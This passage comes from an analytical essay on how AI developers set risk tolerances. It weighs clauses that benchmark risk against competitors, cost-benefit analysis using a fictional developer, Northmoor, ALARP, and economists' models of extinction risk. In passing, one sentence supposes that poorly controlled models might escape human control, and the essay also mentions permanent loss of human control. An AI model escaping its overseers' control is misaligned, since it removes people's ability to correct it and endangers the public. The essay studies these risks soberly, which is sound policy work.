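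Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical tiers where the evidence allows them. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate because there are records of past attacks, and because AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before major damage to strong ones. Those smaller incidents would help analysts correct their estimates. Where the margins of error are too wide, a developer would use detailed scenarios instead, or capabilities if scenarios also proved unworkable.

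The Oxford tiers sort systems by expected harm, but Caputo and colleagues also plot likelihood against severity. That plot would separate Northmoor from a company with the same expected harm from small accidents. They don't say where the boundaries should lie, only that they should depend on society's risk tolerance. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, but they don't define "serious".

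The numbers in other papers, including those of Campos and colleagues, are also illustrations. For instance, Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. This figure equals Northmoor's 1 in 10,000, but it applies to acquiring a weapon, which may never kill anybody.

A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much larger figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses it as the starting point for an economic model. In the scenario, AI systems go from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. The 40% is the forecasters' judgement of what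 a cap might achieve, not of how much risk society ought to accept.

### Comparing a developer with its competitors

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk their model adds to a baseline, rather than absolute risk. This approach is popular partly because it is easier, since nobody has good data on how often AI will contribute to a catastrophe, but a company can test whether its model helps people more than a search engine does. The increase still has to be stated in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

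The result of the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four that developers could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A model that adds a lot of risk relative to the world of 2023 may add almost none if a competitor has already released something similar.

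European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This resembles a comparison with competitors but differs from it in important ways. A railway has an accident record to compare with, and a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls. A new AI model usually joins its competitors and adds to the risk they already pose. GAMAB also sets a minimum safety standard for new systems and doesn't let an operator make an existing system less safe because another operator is careless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

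Yet some AI developers have reserved a right of that sort. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Three of them had clauses about adjusting their own safeguards:

- Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".
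- OpenAI said that it could adjust its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a competitor had released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the competitor.
- Google DeepMind said that it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

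Meta, Microsoft and Amazon built the comparison into how they assess a model. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools, including openly released models, and Amazon looked for "material uplift" over existing research and tools. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, Meta's test means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because the scenario could occur with the other.

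The case for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can use another model. Keeping it would still make a company's products cost more or arrive later than those of less careful competitors. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap responsible developers and might be impossible to sustain unless the whole industry adopted it.

Gan's model somewhat supports this argument. Three companies race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy what all three have at stake. If one slows to the pace that would be best for the three together, the others slow only part of the way, so the total risk falls by much less than it would under a rule for everyone. But the model concerns how fast companies develop AI and holds their safety effort fixed, so it supports the clauses only by analogy. It also supports a common rule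 more strongly than it supports matching a careless competitor. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the companies race and 4.1% when they coordinate.

Some companies justify their clauses by claiming that relaxing their safeguards would barely change the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could verify this. The company would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, and some of those safeguards may be secret. Developers struggle to judge these things even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them.

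Even with perfect information, the claim would hold only if attackers know that the less protected model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either one alone. Other risks grow each time a developer relaxes its safeguards. For example, more people will receive dangerous health advice if a second company weakens its chatbot's safeguards. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could roughly double the chance that at least one escapes.

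The total risk can also grow when each company judges its own contribution correctly. Suppose Northmoor and nine other developers each release two models a year, and each model adds a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which they all consider too small to matter. After one year, the total yearly risk has risen by about 2 in 10,000, twice Northmoor's entire tolerance. After five years, if the models remain available, it has risen by about 1 in 1,000. Each release still passes its test because it is compared with a baseline that includes all earlier releases. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members use these clauses, calls this "risk creep".

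A single careless developer can produce the same result faster if its release lets all the others relax at once. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor would slow this down, but a company can keep that promise and still lower its protections most of the way to the competitor's level. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their competitors' future models in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

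A baseline with a fixed date prevents the drift. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it assessed models before adding safeguards, although its clause on competitors applied to the safeguards. An absolute limit like Northmoor's also prevents the drift, since a competitor's release doesn't change it. Northmoor could still consider marginal risk when it chooses between safeguards, because money is better spent where it prevents more harm.

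Matching a competitor may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the other four provided no protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

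## How does cost-benefit analysis support a stricter or looser tolerance?

Cost-benefit analysis favours the option whose gains, expressed in money, exceed its losses by the most. A developer can use it to argue for accepting more risk or less. Northmoor, a fictional developer, accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. The simplest version of the analysis gives it little reason to adopt a stricter tolerance and would allow a much looser one. That result depends heavily on which costs the analyst counts and who bears them.

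### The steps of the calculation

The analyst starts by listing the options. Suppose Northmoor considers three tolerances: its present 1 in 10,000 a year, a looser 1 in 1,000 and a stricter 1 in 100,000. In practice, the list should also include waiting until better safeguards exist, because almost any release looks good if the only alternative is never to release.

Each option then needs an estimate of its benefits and safety costs. In this invented example, Northmoor's models are worth $300 million a year to their users, after running costs, under all three options. Safeguards cost $4 million a year at the loosest tolerance, $10 million at the current one and $15 million at the strictest.

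The expected harm at the present tolerance is 0.1 deaths a year. To compare deaths with dollars, policy analysts use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is meant for small risks spread over many people, such as Northmoor's, and not for certain death, which hardly anyone would accept for that sum.

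At $14.2 million per life, the event would cost $14.2 billion. The table shows each option's result in millions of dollars a year.

| Yearly tolerance | Benefit to users | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 4 | 14.2 | 281.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 10 | 1.4 | 288.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 15 | 0.1 | 284.9 |

Cost-benefit analysis favors Northmoor's present tolerance of 1 in 10,000 over a stricter or looser one. The general rule is to keep cutting risk until the next reduction would cost more than the harm it prevents. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is justified because it costs $6 million a year and prevents $12.8 million of expected harm. Cutting it further to 1 in 100,000 would cost another $5 million a year and prevent only 0.09 expected deaths a year, worth $1.28 million. The ratio of benefit to cost, which California's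 utilities also use, is about 0.26 for that further cut, below the 1 needed to justify the spending.

American courts sometimes weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether someone took enough care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 ruling that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly lacked one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without one.

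The last step is to vary the assumptions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, varies the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Throughout that range, Northmoor's stricter option costs more than the harm it would prevent, and at $5 million even the present tolerance has a lower net benefit than the loosest one. The death toll matters more: if the event killed 10,000 people, the stricter tolerance would prevent $12.8 million of harm a year, well above its $5 million cost.

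The calculation also leaves out every harm except deaths, which could lead an analyst to reject a safeguard that is worth its cost. Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that Americans' efforts to avoid Covid-19 cost the country nearly 4% of its GDP. A biological attack that killed 1,000 people could frighten many millions more. If it did $50 billion of economic damage, less than 0.2% of American GDP, the stricter tolerance would prevent $5.8 million of expected harm a year and pass the cost-benefit test.

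### How much extra risk a benefit can justify

So far, safeguards have cost money but haven't made the models less useful. In practice, a filter against biological weapons may also refuse legitimate questions from biologists. Suppose that a looser filter would be worth an extra $100 million a year to users. On a plain cost-benefit test, the change is worthwhile if that benefit exceeds the added probability of the event multiplied by the loss. Rearranging gives a break-even formula:

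added yearly probability justified = added yearly benefit / loss if the event occurs

For Northmoor, $100 million divided by $14.2 billion is about 0.7%, or roughly 1 in 140 a year. That is 70 times Northmoor's present tolerance, about 700 times the British criterion for societal risk when extended to 1,000 deaths, and millions of times the Dutch guide value.

The benefit behind this result is modest, equal to $1 per user if Northmoor had 100 million users. If the benefit were $142 per user, the formula would justify killing 1,000 people every year with certainty. The formula puts no upper limit on the loss it can justify, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite loss.

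### Why the calculation and the norms disagree

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. A dollar's worth of convenience for a biologist cancels a dollar's worth of harm to someone who has never heard of Northmoor. Its defenders reply that if the total gain exceeds the total loss, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But the method doesn't require them to, and money can't compensate the dead. Public safety norms give more weight to people who had no say in the risk.

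The method also treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as equal to 1,000 separate deaths, while the Dutch line is far stricter about the disaster. If Northmoor cut the annual chance of such a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to the Dutch value of 1 in a billion, it would prevent about 0.01 expected deaths a year, worth $142,000. If this cost another $5 million a year, Northmoor would be paying about $500 million per expected death prevented. A regulator who required it would have to believe that a large disaster does a great deal of damage beyond the deaths.

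Some of the disagreement is about costs rather than values. Each industry's norms partly reflect how much safety its engineers could achieve at a bearable price. If equally effective safeguards cost far more in AI, a developer can legitimately accept more risk, and where safeguards are cheap, it should reduce risk further than the norm requires. High safeguard costs are a better argument for a looser tolerance than a large estimate of benefits, because outsiders can check what a safeguard costs more easily than what a model is worth.

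Benefits are difficult to estimate, even for a developer that tries to be fair. Caputo and colleagues report that experts at the Oxford meeting on risk tiers considered benefits too diffuse to compare reliably with risks. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, for instance, but it is hard to say how much any one system would help cure cancer. Caputo and colleagues recommend that risk tiers concentrate on harm until benefits can be measured better, though they acknowledge that this neglects what people lose when a useful system is held back.

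If a developer counts benefits, it should use the same baseline for them as for risks. Northmoor can't fairly claim the full value of its model to biologists while counting only the risk the model adds to that of competing models. If a rival's model already gave biologists most of the same help, so that Northmoor's looser filter added $10 million of benefit instead of $100 million, the added risk Northmoor could justify would fall from 0.7% a year to 0.07%.

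### Spending more than the calculation requires

Under Britain's duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. A safeguard that costs slightly more than its calculated benefit is therefore still compulsory.

"Grossly" has no fixed numerical value, but a factor of ten shows the effect. Northmoor's move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents $1.28 million of harm a year, so Northmoor would have to make it at any cost up to $12.8 million, including $5 million. A further move to 1 in a million would prevent only $128,000 of harm a year, so Northmoor would have to make it only at a cost of up to $1.28 million. If it also cost $5 million, Northmoor could stop at 1 in 100,000.

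The outcome therefore depends on the choice of factor. Northmoor could keep its present tolerance with any factor below about 3.9. A developer that cites ALARP should say which factor it used, because two companies with identical costs and risks could both apply the principle in good faith and set tolerances that differ tenfold.

There are good reasons to require more than the plain test does. The company that pays for a safeguard usually also estimates its cost, and has an interest in a high estimate. The people it would protect are mostly outsiders, and the estimate of the risk to them may be too low. A gross disproportion standard gives outsiders a margin against these errors and puts the burden of argument on the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies in safety-critical industries often have to show, before releasing a product, that they couldn't reasonably have reduced its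 risks further.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of selecting safeguards. Under a risk budget, the developer picks whichever safeguards bring the risk down to the accepted level at the lowest cost. They give the hypothetical example of a technique that cuts successful misuse by 10% and costs $500,000. If this cost were annual and the technique cut Northmoor's risk by 10%, it would prevent $142,000 of harm a year, so it would fail the plain test but pass one that allows costs of up to ten times the benefit. Alternatively, a regulator could require certain safeguards whatever they cost. They think this may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk. They suggest security against model theft as one candidate for such a requirement.

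ALARP alone doesn't rule out a looser tolerance. If Northmoor gave harm ten times its normal weight in the break-even formula, $100 million of extra benefit would still justify about 0.07% of added risk a year, seven times its present tolerance. The British scheme prevents this with an upper limit on risk that applies before any weighing of costs, so a developer that adopts ALARP without such a limit lacks that safeguard.

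### The company's costs and society's

All of these figures describe gains and losses to society. Northmoor's own accounts would look different, mostly in ways that favour more risk.

Revenue is a poor measure of social benefit. Suppose a looser tolerance let Northmoor release a model six months early and earn an extra $100 million. If most of that money came from customers who left a rival with a nearly identical model, Northmoor's gain would largely be the rival's loss. Society gains only what customers get beyond what they would otherwise have had, minus the cost of providing it. If that net gain were $20 million, it would justify an added risk of 0.14% a year, rather than the 0.7% that $100 million would justify. Revenue can also understate the benefit, for example when a free chatbot prompts someone to see a doctor in time.

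The company's losses are limited too. If Northmoor is worth $3 billion, a $14.2 billion disaster would bankrupt it, but its shareholders generally wouldn't have to pay the remaining $11.2 billion. To them, the stricter tolerance is worth at most $270,000 a year in avoided losses, compared with $1.28 million to society. If loosening the tolerance brought in $100 million of profit a year, they would gain on average even if it added 3.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. A disaster ten times as bad would cost them nothing extra, so they have the least reason, relative to the harm, to guard against the worst outcomes.

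Insurance would correct some of this if premiums tracked a developer's actual risk. But some harms are too large for insurers to cover in full. Kierans and colleagues make this point about nuclear energy, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiation damage at the most insurance it can get. This should get money to victims quickly, but it does nothing to limit the damage, and the victims or the public must bear whatever exceeds the cap.

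The people who decide whether to deploy transformative AI may also be unusually willing to accept existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make this decision. They think these people's public statements and careers suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push these decision-makers to accept risks they would rather avoid.

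A developer can use these facts to justify a stricter tolerance. If its shareholders would bear only about a fifth of the loss, its ordinary commercial decisions will give too little weight to the other four-fifths. It can correct for that by setting its tolerance in advance, based on society's costs, and refusing to reopen it when a profitable release is at stake. It also has a reason to give harm extra weight, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims, and the argument that winners could pay losers is weakest in that case.

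Self-interest might be enough to justify the stricter tolerance for a much more valuable company. If Northmoor were worth $100 billion and the event would destroy it, the stricter tolerance would save shareholders $9 million a year in expected losses. That exceeds the $5 million cost, even though the same safeguard fails the social test when the analyst counts only deaths. Such a company could sensibly choose a stricter tolerance than that test supports, but it would still have too little reason to prevent disasters that cost society far more than $100 billion.

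### Economists' estimates for AI as a whole

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI in general, with faster growth as the benefit and human extinction as the loss. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue for as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

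Jones values a year of life at 6 times what a person consumes in a year, because a life worth about $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000. The break-even risk today is therefore 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. A yearly risk of 1% passes the test but 2% does not, so a small disagreement about the risk can decide whether to go ahead or stop at once.

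Further growth also becomes less worth the risk as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. At some point, society should stop using the AI. How soon depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and risk aversion of 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

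In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. Jones assumes growth of 2% a year without AI and a death rate of 1% a year. At risk aversion of 2, welfare is 325 units without AI and 341.7 with AI that raises growth to 10%, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. The table shows how this limit varies.

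| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because extra consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives can justify much more. If AI halved the death rate, people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100, and the added years would offset a risk of death directly, which extra consumption can't do. A developer defending a looser tolerance would therefore have a stronger case if it pointed to medical benefits rather than economic growth, provided it could show that its models would deliver them.

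Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse, which would lower the limits on acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner get a much lower figure from a similar model. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, they find that a benevolent planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table gives 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. Jones's model gives 4.9% for risk aversion of 2, but with slower growth.

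Most of that gap seems to come from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, rather than matching it to the figures governments use, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. If they used Jones's value but kept their own growth and discount rates, the acceptable risk would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. They urge caution about their results for a related reason: nobody knows whether people's attitudes to ordinary consumption are a good guide to their attitudes to extinction.

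Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and estimates how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person ($85,000). His main case assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations.

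Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the extinction risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the best level would be zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

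Even spending the 15.8% leaves an extinction risk of 0.67%. The calculation justifies far more spending on safety than anyone now proposes, but it also justifies a risk that regulators in other industries would never allow. A developer therefore can't show that its risk tolerance is strict by pointing to how much it spends on safety.

Other work that focuses on people alive today reaches conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the interests of distant generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also sets future generations aside, but finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable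 than people. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. The two arguments are compatible up to a point, because people who accept a high risk still want it to be as low as possible. But Bostrom's result depends on superintelligence greatly extending people's lives, and it excludes the people who would never be born if a catastrophe occurred.

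A developer cannot adopt one of these percentages as its own tolerance, because they come from comparing the risk of AI as a whole with its benefits to everyone, and a single company supplies only part of those benefits. Under Jones's simple test, AI that adds 10 percentage points to yearly growth would justify a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 60. If Northmoor's models added 0.1 points, the acceptable risk would be about 1 in 6,000. If a competitor would have provided the same growth a few months later, Northmoor could count only the benefit from those months.

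## What if the harm is catastrophic and its probability disputed?

The cost-benefit analysis for Northmoor, the fictional developer, treated 1 in 10,000 a year as the known probability of an event that kills 1,000 people. Nobody knows such a probability that well. Suppose Northmoor is 90% confident in its figure but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100. The average risk is then about 1 in 900 a year:

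0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.00109

That is 10.9 times the original estimate. At $14.2 million per expected death, the expected loss rises from $1.4 million to $15.5 million a year. Almost all of that loss comes from a possibility that Northmoor considers unlikely.

This doubt can change the decision. Stricter safeguards would cut the risk tenfold for another $5 million a year, which looked too expensive when they prevented only $1.28 million of expected harm. If they work equally well at the higher risk, they prevent $13.9 million of expected harm, well above their cost. But if the extra risk comes from a kind of attack that Northmoor hasn't thought of, a better filter against known attacks may not reduce it.

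Severity can matter even more than probability. An event that killed 10 million people would cost $142 trillion at the same value per life. If its probability were 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss would be $14.2 billion, about 47 times what Northmoor's models are worth to their users. The models would pass a cost-benefit test only if the yearly probability were below about 1 in 490,000.

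### Estimating without an accident record

Northmoor can't settle the question by waiting to see whether a disaster happens. Ten years without one would reduce its 10% doubt only to about 9%, because ten such years are likely even if the yearly risk is 1 in 100. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, it would need about 30,000 years without a disaster.

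Developers therefore depend on models of how harm could occur and on expert judgement, and the experts disagree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15% in its model of rival states. That figure also covers outcomes such as permanent loss of human control, while median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5%.

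None of these figures is a yearly risk from one company. To use them, Northmoor would have to assume how the total risk is spread over time and how much of it comes from its own models.

Northmoor could instead estimate how its own assessment might fail. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, list questions a developer should answer, including how likely it is that the developer has overlooked a dangerous capability, failed to detect one, or lacked adequate safeguards. If Northmoor put these chances at 5%, 3% and 2%, and they were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%. Those inputs are guesses too, but a critic can dispute each one separately.

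Risk management standards offer limited support for cost-benefit analysis in these cases. Ziosi and colleagues base their objection to the method on IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques. The method is poorly suited to high uncertainty, and it handles public goods and harms that analysts can't quantify badly. This objection is strongest when a developer decides whether to release a model based on one uncertain total, and weaker when the developer uses the calculation to find out which assumptions would change its decision.

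### Rare disasters that dominate the average

A biological attack that could kill 1,000 people might also kill far more. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event only five times rarer. Each larger event then adds twice as many expected deaths as the one before. Suppose also that each tenfold cut in all the risks costs another $5 million a year. The table shows the best tolerance, expressed as the yearly chance of the 1,000-death event, as an analyst includes larger and larger events.

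| Largest event included (deaths) | Its yearly chance at the present tolerance | Expected deaths a year from all events included | Best tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 1.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 6.25 million | 3.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
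| 100 million | 1 in 31 million | 6.3 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 156 million | 12.7 | 1 in 1 million |

An analyst who ignored events rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year would keep Northmoor's present tolerance, while one who included the 100-million-death event would choose a tolerance 100 times stricter. If each larger event were 50 times rarer than the next smaller one, instead of five times, the present tolerance would be best whichever events the analyst included. No accident record can show which assumption is right.

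Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that such tails can undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. His argument runs as follows:

1. Analysts don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread and must estimate this from limited data.
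2. Allowing for that ignorance makes the tail fatter, because the true spread may be wider than the data suggest.
3. An extra dollar matters more to people as they get poorer. In Weitzman's model, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. In the tail, that value can rise faster than the probability falls. The expected benefit of passing one more dollar to the future is then infinite.

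Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He avoided an infinite answer by putting a large but finite value on the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on that value. In one of his examples, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

Weitzman concluded that anyone who leaves the tail of extreme outcomes out of a climate analysis should have to explain why it doesn't matter. Whether the same applies to another danger depends on how much people know about it. Astronomers know a lot about asteroids from their orbits and past collisions, while nothing comparable limits estimates of how severe global warming could be. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his list of other possible catastrophes, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was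 more serious. By his test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is little experience or settled theory to limit the estimates.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs special assumptions. In his simplified version, expected welfare stays finite as long as

k + 2 > α

where α is risk aversion and a smaller k means a fatter tail. With k at 1.5 and α at 2.5, the result is finite. With k at 1 and α at 3.5, it is infinite. Fat tails are therefore not enough by themselves. Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad, since society would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He added that the theorem says nothing about policy. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the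 choice between policies.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, found that only some of the criticisms succeed. He extended the theorem to policies that reduce a risk without eliminating it, and showed that infinite results can still arise even with moderate risk aversion. But he agreed with the objection to infinite losses. Under other plausible assumptions about welfare, the result is finite and may depend little on the tail. The remaining question, which is partly ethical, is how bad society considers a catastrophe to be.

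Northmoor's expected death toll can't be infinite, because the world's population is finite, but events nobody has observed determine its best tolerance. Using earthquake building codes as an example, Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes to see whether the recommended distance from the fault keeps changing. In Northmoor's table, the best tolerance settles at 1 in a million, so the analysis still gives an answer even though very rare events matter a great deal.

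### Irreversible harm

A simple average also leaves out what a company could learn by waiting, and whether it could act on what it learns. Suppose the event would kill 10,000 people, and a year of research would show whether its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Northmoor's models would be in use for ten years and bring $290 million a year after the cost of safeguards. The models are worth releasing at the lower risk, but at the higher one the expected loss is $1.42 billion a year.

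If Northmoor published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could copy them and Northmoor could never withdraw the model. Publishing now would bring an expected net benefit of $1.35 billion over the ten years. Waiting a year would raise that to $2.23 billion, because Northmoor could cancel the release if the news were bad. If Northmoor kept the weights on its own servers, it could release the model now and withdraw it after a year if necessary, for an expected net benefit of $2.37 billion. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when a release is permanent.

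Keeping a model on Northmoor's servers doesn't make its release fully reversible either. Somebody could steal the model, and withdrawing it would not bring back anyone who died in the first year. Caution can have permanent costs too. Weitzman points out that society can't recover money spent on clean technology that turns out to be unnecessary, and the same is true of money spent on unneeded AI safeguards.

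### Later generations and people who gain nothing

Economists usually discount the future, giving gains and losses less weight the later they come. At 3% a year, a death in 50 years counts for about 23% of a death today. Discounting hardly affects Northmoor's choice between tolerances, because Northmoor pays for safeguards in the same year that they reduce the risk. Discounting matters far more for delayed disasters. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the highest extinction risk that a benevolent planner would accept rises from 0.28% to 1.2% if nearly all of the risk comes 50 years later. The planner would never accept a risk that continued indefinitely and grew as people became richer.

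Extinction also raises the question of whether to count people who would never be born. Counting them can make the loss vastly larger, though how much larger depends on the ethical theory. Millner favours a theory in which an additional life counts as a gain only if its welfare exceeds a set level, which reduces the weight of catastrophes. A developer could publish results with and without future generations. If a safeguard passes the test counting only people alive today, the developer can adopt it without settling whether to count future generations.

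Even among people alive today, an average doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose 90% of the victims of Northmoor's event would not be users of its models. Under the 10% doubt, non-users would face about one expected death a year and might gain nothing. Northmoor should therefore show non-users' gains and losses separately, and it can't use benefits to its customers as evidence that non-users are better off.

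Outsiders also can't rely on developers' own fear of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a catastrophe harms every competitor no matter who causes it. In the model, that harm cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race. The mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he thinks his survival to 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else.

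However, giving extra weight to the worst-off can favour speed over caution. In Bostrom's models, it shortens the best timetable for superintelligence, presumably because old or ill people have the most to gain from faster medical progress.

### Ways to decide without an agreed probability

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for defending cost-benefit analysis, is more cautious than opponents of AI regulation sometimes suggest when they cite him. When nobody can assign a probability to a potential catastrophe, he supports a large margin of safety and asks regulators to achieve it at the lowest cost. Northmoor could do the same by setting a hard upper limit on risk and using cost-benefit analysis only to choose among options below it.

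A limit of this kind still needs a rule for uncertainty. If Northmoor applies its limit of 1 in 10,000 to the average risk, including the 10% doubt, its current risk is 11 times the limit. To comply, it would have to lower its main estimate to about 1 in 109,000, so even the safeguards designed for 1 in 100,000 would leave it slightly over.

The safety margin in the European Union's code of practice serves a similar purpose. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and users who get around safeguards. They find that companies' capability thresholds often have no such margin.

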